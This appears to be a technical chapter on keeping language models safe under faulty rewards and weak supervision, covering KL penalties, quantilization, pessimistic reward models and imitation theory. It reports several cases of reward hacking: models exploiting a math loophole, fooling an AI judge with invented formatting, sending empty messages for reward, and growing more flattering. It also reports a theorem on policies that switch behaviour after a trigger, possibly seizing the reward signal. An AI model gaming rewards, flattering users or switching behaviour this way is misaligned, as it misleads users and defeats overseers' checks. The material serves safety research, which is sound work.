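On hard tasks, even the experts may write flawed answers. In *Iterative Label Refinement Matters More Than Preference Optimization Under Weak Supervision*, Ye, Laidlaw and Steinhardt (2025) studied training in which both demonstrations and comparisons are unreliable. Small language models supplied both, and larger models learned from this data to solve mathematics problems, write database queries and follow instructions safely. After supervised fine-tuning, the larger models did better than the demonstrations they had learned from, but they still copied some of the mistakes. Training them further with DPO brought little or no improvement.

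The strength of the KL penalty helps explain the result. With perfectly reliable comparisons on the mathematics problems, a weak penalty worked best because it let the model change enough to unlearn its mistakes. With unreliable comparisons, a weak penalty led to overoptimization. Only a strong penalty gave any improvement, but it also kept the model close to the flawed version it started from. *The Persona Hierarchy Model* (2026) describes a similar trade-off on coding tasks, where a heavier KL penalty reduced cheating but kept accuracy within 3 percentage points of the untrained model's. An imitation term with a large weight would probably have the same drawback if its demonstrations were wrong.

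Ye and colleagues propose using the comparisons to correct the demonstrations, a method they call *iterative label refinement*.

1. Split the demonstrations into halves and fine-tune a model on each half.
2. Have each model write new responses to the prompts in the half it hasn't seen, where it can't repeat mistakes it has memorized.
3. Ask the unreliable judge to compare each new response with the existing demonstration.
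4. Replace a demonstration when the judge prefers the new response, up to 15% of the dataset per round, starting with the most confident verdicts.
5. Fine-tune a fresh model on the revised dataset, and repeat.

The fresh start allows large changes without carrying over the previous model's errors. Refinement beat DPO in all four combinations of models and tasks. It also beat DPO when hurried people replaced the small models. They spent one or two minutes writing each of 1,000 demonstrations and up to a minute on each comparison. Performance got worse when Ye and colleagues replaced demonstrations without using a judge.

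When the comparisons were reliable, the revised demonstrations were nearly as accurate as a model trained on correct answers, and sometimes more accurate. This suggests that the company's experts might achieve more by judging proposed replacements than by writing a few more answers, since judging is usually quicker. But the judge has to be right more than half the time. Users who prefer flattery 60% of the time would tend to replace honest demonstrations with flattering ones, and each round could make the dataset worse.

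### Recent uses in reinforcement learning

In 2026, researchers mostly combined imitation with reinforcement learning to teach models difficult tasks. Reinforcement learning alone can't reinforce a solution that the model never finds, but a demonstration can supply one. The simplest approach adds the two losses with equal weight, as *From Off-Policy to On-Policy* (2026) does for agents that operate graphical interfaces. Other methods vary the weight. CHORD, described in *Off-Context GRPO* (2026), adjusts the overall weight during training and gives individual words or word fragments their own weights. SRFT, described in *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (2026), adds four imitation and reinforcement terms and weights them according to the model's uncertainty. *GFT* (2026) cautions that imitation depends heavily on the quality of the demonstrations, and that copying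 a single expert solution discourages the model from exploring others.

These methods generally assume that the reward is correct. Deng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Directional Alignment Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, tested a case where it was wrong. They trained a 3-billion-parameter model on mathematics problems with a loophole that let it earn reward without solving them. They first fine-tuned the model briefly on clean examples and recorded the main directions in which its parameters moved. During reinforcement learning, they kept only the part of each update that lay along those directions, instead of adding an imitation loss.

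The table shows the true reward, which they measured with the loophole closed.

| Method | Best during training | After one pass through the data | After two passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain reinforcement learning | 0.51 | 0.19 | 0.00 |
| One trusted direction | 0.52 | 0.52 | 0.51 |
| Five trusted directions | 0.53 | 0.52 | 0.53 |
| Ten trusted directions | 0.54 | 0.53 | 0.51 |

The restriction applies to every update, so it also limits what the model can learn on prompts that the clean examples don't cover. An imitation loss can't do this directly. But the restriction may only delay exploitation of the loophole. Plain reinforcement learning was exploiting it within about 50 steps, while the versions with five and ten directions went about 200 steps without doing so, and the version with one direction went at least 400. Deng and colleagues didn't test planted examples, whose updates might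 lie partly along the trusted directions.

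## Penalizing distance from a trusted reference policy

The usual KL penalty discourages rare harmful acts more strongly than an imitation term does. A reference policy fine-tuned on only 200 expert answers might not be fully trustworthy, but we can assume for now that it is. How much harm can a policy still do while staying close to the reference policy?

### The policy that the penalty produces

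Earlier examples used the solution of the penalized objective, average reward − τ · D(π ‖ π_ref), without proof:

π*(y) = π_ref(y) · e^(r(y)/τ) / Z

where Z is the rescaling factor. The proof is short. Solving this formula for r(y) and substituting the result into the objective makes π_ref cancel, which leaves

τ ln Z − τ · D(π ‖ π*)

The first term doesn't depend on π. A KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are identical, so the objective is highest when π equals π*.

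Because the reward is in an exponent, small changes in τ can have large effects. Suppose the reference policy gives a disastrous answer once in a million answers, and the reward model wrongly scores that answer 1 point above all the others. With τ = 1, the disastrous answer appears 2.7 times in a million. With τ = 0.1 it appears 2.2% of the time, and with τ = 0.05 it appears 99.8% of the time.

### What a KL budget allows

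Kwa and colleagues note that trainers often adjust τ during training to keep the divergence near a target. This target serves as a *KL budget*, the total amount the trained policy may diverge from the reference policy over a whole response or task. Small differences add up, so a policy that diverges from the reference by 0.01 nats per word uses 10 nats over a 1,000-word answer.

The cheapest way to raise the probability of one act from p₀ to p is to scale down everything else evenly. This costs

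p · ln(p/p₀) + (1 − p) · ln( (1 − p)/(1 − p₀) )

For an act with a probability of one in a million under the reference policy, the budget allows the following.

| KL budget (nats) | Highest possible probability of the act |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.2% |
| 1 | 9.5% |
| 4.6 | 38% |
| 10 | 76% |
| 13.8 | 100% |

The penalty is weak here because it depends on the logarithm of the increase in the act's probability. If the act becomes 10,000 times as likely, so that it happens 1% of the time, the logarithm is only 9.2, and the formula multiplies it by the new probability, 0.01.

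Budgets of this size are realistic. *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (Xu, Kang and colleagues, 2025) reports that a 1-billion-parameter model, trained to summarize texts with an ordinary KL penalty, ended up 9.2 nats from its reference policy. That is enough to raise the probability of an act from one in a million to 71%. This is an upper limit, since training would raise the probability that far only if the act earned a high reward. Still, a KL of 9.2 nats is no evidence that rare disasters have stayed rare.

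### Quantilization

*Quantilization*, which Jessica Taylor proposed in 2016, directly limits how much more likely each answer can become. The policy ranks the reference policy's possible answers by measured reward, keeps the top fraction q, and samples from those in proportion to their original probabilities. With q = 0.01, it samples from the best-scoring 1% of what the reference policy would have done, so each of these answers becomes 100 times as likely and all others get a probability of zero.

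No act can therefore become more than 1/q times as likely as before, whatever is wrong with the reward. The one-in-a-million disaster happens at most once in 10,000 answers. The same limit applies to any harm that adds up over answers. If the reference policy causes an average of $1 of damage per answer, the quantilized policy causes an average of at most $100 per answer.

A limit on the *chi-squared divergence* is a compromise between quantilization and a KL budget. This divergence is

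χ²(π ‖ π_ref) = average of π(y)/π_ref(y) over the policy's own answers − 1

For the quantilized policy, the ratio is always 100, so its chi-squared divergence is 99 and its KL divergence is ln 100, or 4.6 nats. The table compares quantilization with KL and chi-squared limits set to these values. The last row shows how much each method could raise the average reward if the reward were accurate and normally distributed.

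| | KL limit of 4.6 nats | Chi-squared limit of 99 | Quantilization with q = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest probability of an act with a base rate of 1 in 1,000 | 75% | 32% | 10% |
| Base rate of 1 in a million | 38% | 1.0% | 0.01% |
| Base rate of 1 in a billion | 25% | 0.03% | 0.00001% |
| Best gain in reward (standard deviations) | 3.03 | 2.75 | 2.67 |

Making an act a thousand times rarer under the reference policy lowers the quantilization limit a thousandfold and the chi-squared limit about 32-fold, but hardly changes the KL limit. The extra protection sacrifices little of the gain in this example, since quantilization still achieves 88% of what the KL budget allows.

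The chatbot company could get the same protection by generating 100 answers from the reference policy and showing the user the highest-scoring one. The chance that the disastrous answer is among the 100 is at most 100 in a million. The drawback is that the company has to generate 100 answers for each one it shows.

The limit helps only if the reference policy is rarely harmful. If that policy gives harmful answers 1% of the time, quantilization with q = 0.01 allows the harmful share to reach 100%. The method also has to apply to the whole task, because an agent that quantilized each of ten steps separately could make a particular sequence of steps 100^10 times as likely as under the reference policy.

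Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017), in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, analysed a version for an agent that moves between states, some of which report a false reward. Rewards run from 0 to 1. The agent explores every state, picks one at random from those with an observed reward of at least δ, and stays there. Suppose that a share c of all states is corrupt, and that at least a share 1 − δ of them have a true reward of δ or more. In the worst case, all the corrupt states pass the threshold and are worth nothing, so the agent's average true reward is at least

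δ · (1 − c/(1 − δ))

The best threshold is δ = 1 − √c. If 0.1% of states are corrupt, the agent loses at most about 0.06 out of a maximum of 1. Under the same conditions, an agent that maximizes the observed reward can lose nearly the full 1.

Everitt and colleagues also ran a small simulation on a grid with one corrupt tile, which displayed a reward of 1 but had a true reward of 0, and one or more good tiles worth 0.9. With four good tiles, a standard learning agent averaged an observed reward of 0.92 and a true reward of 0.01. A quantilizing agent with a threshold of δ = 0.8 had almost the same observed reward but a true reward of 0.77. With only one good tile, its true reward at that threshold fell to 0.05, and the best of the three thresholds tested gave 0.38. The quantilizing agent's random choice helps when good options greatly outnumber corrupt ones, but even then the agent sometimes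 picks the corrupt tile and stays on it. Everitt and colleagues left a practical version of their general method to future work.

### Chi-squared penalties

The chi-squared divergence also limits how far a reward model's errors can grow as the policy changes. Suppose the reward model's mean squared error is e² on the reference policy's answers. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, its average error on the new policy's answers is at most

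e · √(1 + χ²)

If e is 0.1, a chi-squared limit of 99 keeps the average error below 1. A KL limit gives no such guarantee, because it allows the policy to concentrate on rare answers where the reward model is badly wrong.

*Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* (Huang, Zhan and colleagues, 2024) uses this to design a variant of direct preference optimization. It changes one line of code, adding half the chi-squared divergence to the KL divergence in the penalty. If rewards range from 0 to R, training with a KL penalty alone can make an answer up to about e^(R/τ) times as likely as before. The combined penalty lowers that limit to the order of 1 + R/τ. For R = 1 and τ = 0.05, the limits are about 485 million with the KL penalty alone and 21 with the combined penalty.

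In the paper's main example, the reference policy gives a safe answer, with a reward of 0.5, half the time. It gives each of two rare answers with probability 1/(2n), where n is the number of comparisons. One rare answer is worth 1 and the other 0, as are all the remaining answers. Often neither rare answer appears in the data, so the learner can't tell which of two reward models is right and may swap the two answers' rewards. Suppose it does, with n = 1,000 and τ = 0.05. The KL penalty then produces a policy that gives the worthless rare answer 96% of the time. With the combined penalty, the policy gives that answer 0.5% of the time and the safe answer 99% of the time.

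The KL penalty would work much better here with a better choice of τ. At τ = 0.145, the policy gives the safe answer 94% of the time. But Huang and colleagues also construct a harder case in which no value of τ works well, and they show that the imitation term Liu and colleagues derived doesn't fix the problem. The combined penalty has a similar guarantee that does hold in this case, but that guarantee also covers only errors from too little data, not a bias that raters share.

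A theorem by Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, does allow for a biased reward. It requires only that the measured and true rewards have a positive correlation ρ on the reference policy's behaviour. Measuring each gain in standard deviations under the reference policy, they prove that

true gain ≥ (1/ρ) · ( measured gain − √( (1 − ρ²) · χ² ) )

Suppose ρ = 0.6 and training raises the measured reward by 0.9 standard deviations with a chi-squared divergence of 1. The square root is then 0.8, so the true reward has risen by at least 0.17 standard deviations. At a divergence of 99, the measured reward would have to rise by more than 8 standard deviations to guarantee any improvement, but a normally distributed reward can rise by at most 2.75 at that divergence. In practice, the theorem can guarantee improvement only for fairly small departures from the reference policy.

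If the 200 checked answers in the company's trusted set are a random sample from the reference policy, the company could use them to estimate a correlation of 0.6 to within about 0.09. But the sample would almost certainly miss very rare, disastrous answers. If one answer in a million is 1,000 standard deviations worse than average, that answer doubles the variance of the true reward and lowers the correlation from 0.6 to about 0.42.

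Laidlaw and colleagues tested penalties in several simulations with faulty rewards. In one, self-driving cars earned reward for raising average traffic speed, when the real goal was to shorten journeys. Without a penalty, the cars learned to block the on-ramps so that motorway traffic could move freely. In another, an insulin controller earned reward for saving money as well as for keeping patients healthy. For a chatbot, a small reward model provided the training signal and a larger one stood in for true quality. The table gives each method's true reward at its best penalty strength. Higher is better, and numbers are comparable only within a column.

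| Method | Traffic | Insulin | Chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | −2.28 | −72.6 | 16.37 |
| No penalty | −57.38 | −599.0 | 9.16 |
| KL penalty on actions | −1.33 | −73.4 | 16.81 |
| Chi-squared penalty on actions | −1.29 | −74.8 | 16.94 |
| KL penalty on situations and actions | −1.25 | −48.9 | – |
| Chi-squared penalty on situations and actions | −1.15 | −47.6 | – |
| Training on the true reward | −0.93 | −43.4 | – |

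Having a penalty mattered far more than which divergence it used. For the chatbot, the difference between KL and chi-squared was smaller than the variation between runs with the KL penalty. Whether the penalty compared decisions or the situations they led to mattered more than the choice of divergence. The insulin controller could stay close to the reference policy in each decision, giving slightly less insulin every time, while patients' blood sugar drifted far outside the healthy range. Penalizing differences in the situations prevented this. The two kinds of penalty are the same for a chatbot that writes a single response, but they can differ for agents that take many steps.

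Xu and colleagues found no clear advantage for the chi-squared penalty either. They used a language model to judge each method's summaries against summaries written by people. Huang and colleagues' method won 39.2% of the time, ordinary reinforcement learning with a KL penalty won 40.2%, and standard direct preference optimization won 38.8%.

### When reward errors have heavy tails

The budget calculation shows what a policy can do with a few nats, but Kwa and colleagues proved that with some reward errors, a policy needs almost none to earn a very high reward. A distribution is *heavy-tailed* if the probability of extreme values shrinks more slowly than any exponential. If the rewards of the reference policy's answers are heavy-tailed, then some policy can reach any target average reward, however high, within any KL budget, however small, and the proof constructs such a policy.

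1. Choose a high threshold t, and let F(t) be the probability that an answer from the reference policy scores above it.
2. Raise the total probability of these answers to c/t, for some constant c, and scale down the rest.
3. The average reward rises by about c or more, because answers worth at least t now appear with probability c/t.
4. The KL cost is about (c/t) · ln( (c/t)/F(t) ). With a heavy tail, −ln F(t) grows more slowly than t, so the cost approaches zero as t rises.

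The table shows how far the policy moves from the reference policy when it raises the average reward by at least 10, for a heavy tail where F(t) = 1/t³ and a light tail where F(t) = e^(−t).

| Threshold t | New probability of exceeding it | KL cost with the heavy tail | KL cost with the light tail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10% | 1.06 nats | 9.7 nats |
| 1,000 | 1% | 0.15 nats | 9.9 nats |
| 1,000,000 | 0.001% | 0.0003 nats | 10.0 nats |

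In the last row, the policy behaves like the reference policy in 99,999 out of 100,000 answers. If the extreme scores are errors, the average true value of its answers is no higher than the reference policy's, even though the measured reward is very high and the KL penalty is close to zero. Kwa and colleagues call this *catastrophic Goodhart*, after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good measure when people make it a target.

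The theorem shows that such policies exist, but training won't necessarily find them. Kwa and colleagues think the reward and the KL divergence would more likely both keep growing, in which case the true value might grow too. They are more pessimistic about training with a fixed KL budget. Once a policy has found some high-scoring errors, it can raise the measured reward by making them more extreme, and improving its other answers may add little.

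With light-tailed errors, the outcome can be much better. Suppose the measured reward is the true value plus an independent error, and both are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. The factor e^(r/τ) then splits into one factor for the value and one for the error, so training raises the average of each by 1/τ. Half of the KL divergence comes from raising the error, so at a divergence of 4.6 nats the true value rises by 2.1 standard deviations, compared with 3.0 for an accurate reward. The true value still grows without limit as the penalty weakens. Kwa and colleagues proved that this holds whenever value and error are independent and light-tailed and the possible value has no upper limit.

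Quantilization samples at random from the reference policy's answers that score above a threshold. If the error in the score is independent of the true value and has a sufficiently heavier tail, the average true value of the sampled answers falls back to the reference policy's average as the threshold rises. The limit on harm still holds, but making q, the fraction of answers above the threshold, very small may bring no benefit.

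### Tests on reward models, and why light tails aren't enough

To find out which case applies in practice, Kwa and colleagues examined two public reward models, with 1.4 billion and 7 billion parameters. They scored 30,000 random strings of text with each model, and 16,000 strings written by a chat model with the larger one. The scores looked roughly normal, except that the larger model's scores on random text were ambiguous.

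They also searched for text that the larger model scored as highly as possible, because random samples give little information about extremes. The best string they found was extraordinarily unlikely under the chat model. Producing it 1% of the time would add 13.35 nats of divergence from the chat model and raise the average reward by less than 0.03. This suggests that the reward model's errors are light-tailed, though a stronger search of the more than 10^2000 possible strings might find something worse.

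Trainers can rule out the heavy-tailed case by limiting the reward at both ends. That may be harmless for a chatbot's ratings, but it can introduce new errors when the true stakes are unlimited. Kwa and colleagues give the example of a share-trading agent, which would have no reason to avoid enormous losses if all losses beyond some point counted the same.

The guarantee for light-tailed errors also requires the errors to be independent of the true value, which Kwa and colleagues think is false in practice. In their counterexample, the errors are light-tailed and average zero at every level of quality. Quality is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. The error has a standard deviation of 2 for answers within one standard deviation of average quality, and is zero for all others. The highest scores then nearly always belong to mediocre answers with large positive errors, because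 answers good enough to earn those scores without error are rarer. Selecting for ever higher scores therefore brings average quality back to where it started.

Dependence between a reward model's errors and true quality may explain an earlier result. In 2022, Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured overoptimization by training policies on small reward models and judging them with a large one. As the policies moved further from the reference, their true quality first rose and then fell. If reward models have light-tailed errors, this fall would not have happened had the errors been independent of quality, so Kwa and colleagues suspect that the policies had learned to give answers with features that raised the score and lowered the quality. Flattery is a plausible example of such a feature, since it can make an answer more popular with users and also less accurate.

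### Pessimistic reward models

A KL penalty discourages good departures from the reference policy as much as bad ones. Xu and colleagues instead tried to make the reward model conservative, so that the policy could move any distance from the reference.

1. Train an ordinary reward model on the comparisons.
2. For each prompt, generate 64 answers from a fixed model and pick the one that the reward model scores highest.
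3. Adjust the reward model to lower the scores of these winning answers relative to those of typical answers, while still fitting the comparisons. Repeat the last two steps.
4. Train the policy on the finished reward model.

An answer keeps a high score only if the comparisons support it. The table gives the KL divergence from the reference policy and the share of summaries that the judge preferred to human-written ones. That share was 25.6% before reinforcement learning.

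| Reward model | With a KL penalty | Without a KL penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 40.2% (9.2 nats) | 7.2% (192.6 nats) |
| Pessimistic | 36.0% (11.6 nats) | 40.8% (114.0 nats) |

With the pessimistic model, the KL penalty was unnecessary, and adding it made the results worse. The pessimistic model's best score was only 0.6 points above the ordinary method's, but the policy reached that score at a distance of 114 nats from the reference policy. A large divergence therefore doesn't prove overoptimization.

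At 114 nats, though, the reference policy no longer protects against rare disasters, and protection depends entirely on the reward model. Xu and colleagues lower only the scores that the comparisons don't support, so nothing in their method specifically penalizes flattery that most raters prefer, or answers that an attacker's planted comparisons favour. The experiments also used only small models on two tasks, summaries and film reviews.

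### Gradient regularization and reference resets

*Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues, 2026) argues that a faulty high score tends to collapse after a small change to the answer, whereas the score of a truly good answer should survive small changes. *Gradient regularization* penalizes the squared length of the gradient that training follows, without using a reference policy. This steers the policy towards high scores that survive small changes.

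They trained 3-billion-parameter models to follow instructions and had GPT-4.1 Nano compare the models' responses with reference answers. The win rate was 26.3% before reinforcement learning and 44.2% after training without a penalty. It was 52.8% with a KL penalty and 59.2% with gradient regularization.

They also tested *reference resets*, which keep the KL penalty but periodically replace the reference policy with the current one. On a summarization task judged by a large reward model, resets raised the win rate of a 1-billion-parameter model from 62.2% to 78.1%. Resets gave large gains in three of four models and made almost no difference in the fourth.

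Resets have a serious drawback for a company that trusts its original reference policy, because they weaken that policy's constraint on training. In the ideal solution, each round multiplies the probabilities by e^(r/τ) again, so i rounds have the same effect as dividing τ by i. With τ = 1, an undeserved reward advantage of 1.38 makes a one-in-a-million act only about four times as likely after one round, but after ten rounds the policy does it about half the time. Ackermann and colleagues did find that resets helped more than simply using a weaker KL penalty, and they attribute the difference to training settling on flatter regions between resets.

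Gradient regularization could also fail if the reward model has a broad plateau of high scores for bad answers. Ackermann and colleagues acknowledge this, though they didn't see it happen. A bias that most raters share, such as a preference for flattery, could plausibly produce such a plateau, because flattering answers would keep their high scores however they were worded.

### Whether developers still use a KL penalty

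Developers differ on whether to use the KL penalty, according to the reports that Ackermann and colleagues cite. In 2025, the teams behind GLM-4.5 and Olmo, two families of openly available models, dropped the penalty for tasks where a program can check the answer. The penalty slows training and limits how much a model can learn. The team behind Kimi, another open model, kept it to make training more stable.

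Whether it is safe to drop the penalty depends on the reward. Ackermann and colleagues trained small models on school mathematics problems, first with a program that checked the final answer and format, and then with a language model as the judge. The table shows the share of test problems the trained models actually solved.

| Source of reward and model size | No penalty | KL penalty | Gradient regularization |
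|---|---|---|---|
| Program, 0.5 billion parameters | 52.1% | 44.2% | 56.2% |
| Program, 1.5 billion | 72.9% | 72.4% | 75.7% |
| AI judge, 0.5 billion | 20.7% | 24.2% | 41.0% |
| AI judge, 1.5 billion | 1.9% | 55.5% | 67.8% |

When a program checked the answers, the KL penalty did not help, and it made the smaller model worse. With an AI judge, the larger model solved 37.5% of the problems before training and almost none after training without a penalty. Models trained this way had learned to fool the judge with extra brackets and invented formatting tags, even though the judge was given the correct answers. The chatbot company's reward comes from users' opinions and has no answer key, so the success of penalty-free training in mathematics is a poor reason for the company to drop the penalty.

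## When the reference policy is itself learned from limited data

The limits in the previous section apply to a policy's distance from its reference policy, so they protect users only if the reference policy behaves as the experts would. The chatbot company has only 200 of the experts' answers and a model trained to imitate them, not the experts' full policy.

Training an imitator makes D(experts ‖ imitator) small, because the imitation loss averages over the experts' own answers. Safety depends on D(trained model ‖ experts), which averages over what the trained model does. Keeping the trained model close to the imitator doesn't guarantee that this second divergence is small. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024), in *RL, But Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do*, give a counterexample that amounts to tossing coins. Suppose the experts never give a certain harmful answer, the imitator gives it 1%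 of the time, and the trained model behaves exactly like the imitator. Then

D(experts ‖ imitator) = ln(1/0.99) = 0.01 nats

D(trained model ‖ imitator) = 0

D(trained model ‖ experts) = infinite

The last line stays infinite however small the 1% becomes, unless it reaches exactly zero.

A few examples rarely justify giving a response zero probability. Suppose a kind of prompt has two possible responses, one safe and one harmful, and the experts gave the safe one all 200 times. A common precaution is to add one imaginary example of each response, so that the imitator doesn't treat everything unseen as impossible. The imitator then gives the harmful response a probability of 1/202, and a KL budget of 5.3 nats from the imitator is enough to make that response certain. If the experts would really give it once in 10^12 times, the same budget measured from the experts would allow it at most 21%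 of the time.

Some theory covers the direction that safety needs. *Provably Efficient Policy-Reward Co-Pretraining for Adversarial Imitation Learning* (2026) bounds D(imitator ‖ expert) for an imitator smoothed in roughly this way. One term in the bound depends on how unlikely each action is under the expert, so it becomes infinite if the smoothing gives some probability to an action that the expert never takes. *Reverse-KL Policy Distillation* (2026) analyses learners that aim for a small divergence from the expert over a whole episode. Its guarantees require that rare episodes with a very large divergence contribute little to the average, which is a strong assumption when the concern is rare disasters.

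In unfamiliar situations, an imitator may predict the experts' actions with far too much confidence, or it may assign probability to actions they would never take. Either error causes problems when the imitator becomes the reference policy.

### Too much confidence away from the demonstrations

Rudner, Lu and colleagues (2022), in *On Pathologies in KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning from Expert Demonstrations*, studied overconfident imitators in simulated robots, whose actions are continuous numbers such as the force on a joint. The usual imitator is a neural network that outputs a mean μ₀ and a standard deviation σ₀ for the action in each situation. If the trained policy has mean μ and standard deviation σ, its divergence from the imitator is

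D = ln(σ₀/σ) + (σ² + (μ − μ₀)²) / (2σ₀²) − 1/2

The penalty also pulls each action a back towards μ₀. Its gradient contains the factor (a − μ₀)/σ₀², so for a fixed gap between a and μ₀, the pull grows in proportion to 1/σ₀². The table gives both quantities for σ = 0.1 and a gap of 0.5.

| Imitator's variance (σ₀²) | KL divergence (nats) | Strength of the pull |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 1.6 | 2 |
| 0.01 | 12.5 | 50 |
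| 0.001 | 128 | 500 |

A strong pull toward the reference policy makes sense where the experts always act alike. But Rudner and colleagues found that the networks' predicted variance shrank in situations far from the demonstrations, where it should have been largest. Training compares the predicted variance with the experts' actions only in demonstrated situations, and nothing in the loss keeps it high elsewhere. A robot that strays from the demonstrated path is then penalized heavily unless it copies the reference policy's action, which may be little better than a guess.

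To measure the damage, they fixed the imitator's mean actions to ones that achieved 60% of the best performance and set its variance to 0.01, 0.005 or 0.001 everywhere. As the variance fell, the KL divergence and the gradients exploded, and the trained policy performed worse. Even smaller variances caused numerical overflow.

To fix this, they replace the network with a *Gaussian process*, which predicts an action from the new situation's similarity to the demonstrated ones. With one noise-free demonstration whose correlation with the new situation is c, the prediction's variance is 1 − c² times its original value. That is 19% of the original at c = 0.9 and 99% at c = 0.1, so the imitator becomes less certain as the robot moves away from the demonstrations.

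On three simulated walking and running tasks, with 15 demonstrations each, this gave faster learning and better final results than earlier methods. On a harder task, opening a door with a robot hand, 25 demonstrations were enough to reach a 90% success rate within 100,000 steps of practice. AWAC, the leading earlier method, needed four times as many. To check that the variance was responsible, Rudner and colleagues compared imitators that had the same mean actions and differed only in their variance. The mean actions alone opened the door about 80% of the time. Training with the Gaussian process's variance raised success to nearly 100%, but with variances from neural networks it never exceeded 20% and later declined.

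Those networks included *ensembles*, which combine several separately trained networks and treat their disagreement as uncertainty. The networks' variance also had a minimum of about 0.01, which didn't solve the problem either. With 15,000 data points, the Gaussian process took 47 seconds per round of training instead of 12. But on one of the running tasks, it did as well with a single 1,000-step demonstration as with all 15, and using just one would have cut the time to about 16 seconds.

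*Real-world Reinforcement Learning from Suboptimal Interventions* (2025) also models the human reference policy with a spread that varies by situation. A KL limit in each situation then restricts how far the policy's average action can move from the human average, allowing more movement where human actions vary more.

A wide reference policy helped in these tasks because the reward was correct, so away from the demonstrations the robot could ignore the imitator and learn from success and failure. If the reward is faulty, the same freedom lets the policy exploit the reward in the situations where the trusted examples provide the least guidance.

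### Behaviour that the demonstrations can't rule out

Cohen and colleagues studied imitators that rule out as few hypotheses as possible in advance. A *Bayesian imitator* considers many hypotheses about how the experts choose their actions. Each hypothesis starts with a prior weight, which rises or falls according to how well the hypothesis predicts the demonstrations. The imitator then averages the hypotheses' predictions in proportion to their current weights.

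Suppose the company's chatbot works as an assistant that keeps one continuous record, and the imitator reads the whole record before each prediction. All the demonstrations date from 2026. Two hypotheses fit them equally well:

- The experts always correct the user.
- The experts correct the user until the end of 2026 and always flatter after that.

The second hypothesis takes longer to describe. If its description is ten bits longer and that makes its prior weight 2^10 times smaller than the first's, it has a weight of 1/1,025. A million more demonstrations from 2026 wouldn't change this.

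A policy that flatters in every answer from 2027 onwards incurs a penalty of ln 1,025, or 6.9 nats, for the first one. That answer contradicts the first hypothesis, so the imitator then predicts flattery, and later flattering answers add no penalty. If the imitator had instead given each answer an independent 1 in 1,025 chance of being flattering, the penalty for 1,000 flattering answers would have been 6,900 nats.

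Cohen and colleagues prove a general version for *Solomonoff induction*, an idealized form of Bayesian prediction. Its hypotheses are all the programs that could generate the data, and a program of L bits has a prior weight of 2^−L. Let K(x) be the length of the shortest program that describes x. Take any event E that has never happened before, a reward function U, and a target reward v just below the best that any policy can expect. When E happens, some policy can achieve more than v from then on while diverging from the imitator by at most

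Δ = K(U) + K(E) + K(v·ξ) + d bits

in total, where ξ is the probability that the imitator gave to the history so far and d is a constant. One bit is 0.69 nats. The proof builds the policy as follows.

1. Take any program that might describe the experts. Write a variant that behaves identically until E happens, and then searches for a policy with an expected reward above v and follows it.
2. The additions take at most Δ bits, so the variant's prior weight is at least 2^−Δ times the original's.
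3. Until E happens, both programs make the same predictions, so no amount of data changes the ratio of their weights.
4. The same is true for every program. When E first happens, the variants therefore hold at least 2^−Δ of the imitator's total weight, and they all now predict the reward-seeking policy.
5. The imitator thus gives any later sequence of actions at least 2^−Δ times the probability that the reward-seeking policy gives it. The divergence is at most Δ bits, however long the policy runs.

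A trained policy can imitate the experts perfectly until E happens, then use its whole KL budget to switch to other behavior. The bound doesn't depend on how safe the experts are. If near-maximal reward requires something disastrous, such as taking control of the reward signal, a KL constraint with a budget above Δ doesn't prevent it.

### How much the theorem depends on idealization

The number of demonstrations doesn't appear in Δ. More data helps only by including more of the simple events, so that the next new one takes longer to describe. Cohen and colleagues prove that the complexity of the simplest event that hasn't yet occurred grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. The function log₂ log₂ t rises only from 2.9 to 5.3 as t goes from 200 to a trillion, and the complexity eventually grows even more slowly.

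The proof of this uses events of the form "the clock reaches step T", where T is a number with a short description, such as 10^100. A real assistant will never reach that step, so the proof may overstate how many simple surprises the assistant would meet in its lifetime. Cohen and colleagues give self-driving cars as a practical parallel, since the cars keep encountering road conditions that are unprecedented even in enormous datasets. For the chatbot, a new year, a new product or a change in the law would be an equally good example.

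The size of Δ also matters. The paper describes d as small, just enough code for a search, Bayes' rule and a few conditions. But even 100 bytes of code is 800 bits, or 555 nats, and the policies in the previous section's summarization experiments ended up about 9 nats from their reference under an ordinary KL penalty. At that size, the theorem would not show that a realistic budget is unsafe. The term K(v·ξ) is also difficult to estimate. Nobody can run Solomonoff induction exactly, and a neural network may give much more or much less weight to a sudden change in behaviour. The theorem is better evidence that demonstrations alone can't rule out such changes than it is a guide to how much KL divergence they require.

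The choice of divergence also affects the damage. A limit on *total variation distance*, which adds up the differences in probability, would be worse than a KL limit. Cohen and colleagues show that the best policy under such a limit raises the probability only of reward-maximizing actions, even if the reference is a perfect copy of the experts. Quantilization, which caps how much more likely any course of action can become, should do better than either. With q = 0.01 applied to the whole record, the switch to flattery in the earlier example could happen at most 9.8% of the time, while a KL budget of 6.9 nats would allow it every time.

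### A teacher that learns to say nothing

Cohen and colleagues tested part of the argument on Mixtral, an openly available language model, using the version trained only to predict text. The model wrote both sides of a conversation between a teacher and a student. The researchers then trained the teacher with reinforcement learning, with the original Mixtral as the reference policy. The reward was a small sentiment classifier's score, from 0 to 1, for how positive each student reply sounded.

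They first tried the usual constant KL penalty, but couldn't find a strength that worked. A weak penalty had no effect once the teacher had found a high-reward strategy, and a strong one kept the teacher from learning anything. They therefore built the limit into the policy, so that its total KL divergence from the reference policy could not exceed 10 or 20 nats per conversation of 256 tokens (words or pieces of words).

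With a budget of 20 nats, the teacher learned to send empty messages. The student usually answered with another empty message, which the classifier scored as neutral, worth 0.5. Empty messages take up little space, so a conversation could contain many more of them and earn more reward in total. The teacher also switched from double to single line spacing to fit in even more. With 10 nats it couldn't do all of this, but it still used most of its budget to move towards sending empty messages.

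Most of the penalty came from the first few messages. After a run of empty messages, Mixtral predicted more of them, so continuing added very little to the penalty, just as flattering answers added little after the first one.

GPT-3.5 Turbo compared pairs of conversations to judge which teacher was better, and which was more complex or unpredictable.

| Comparison | Judged better | Judged more complex |
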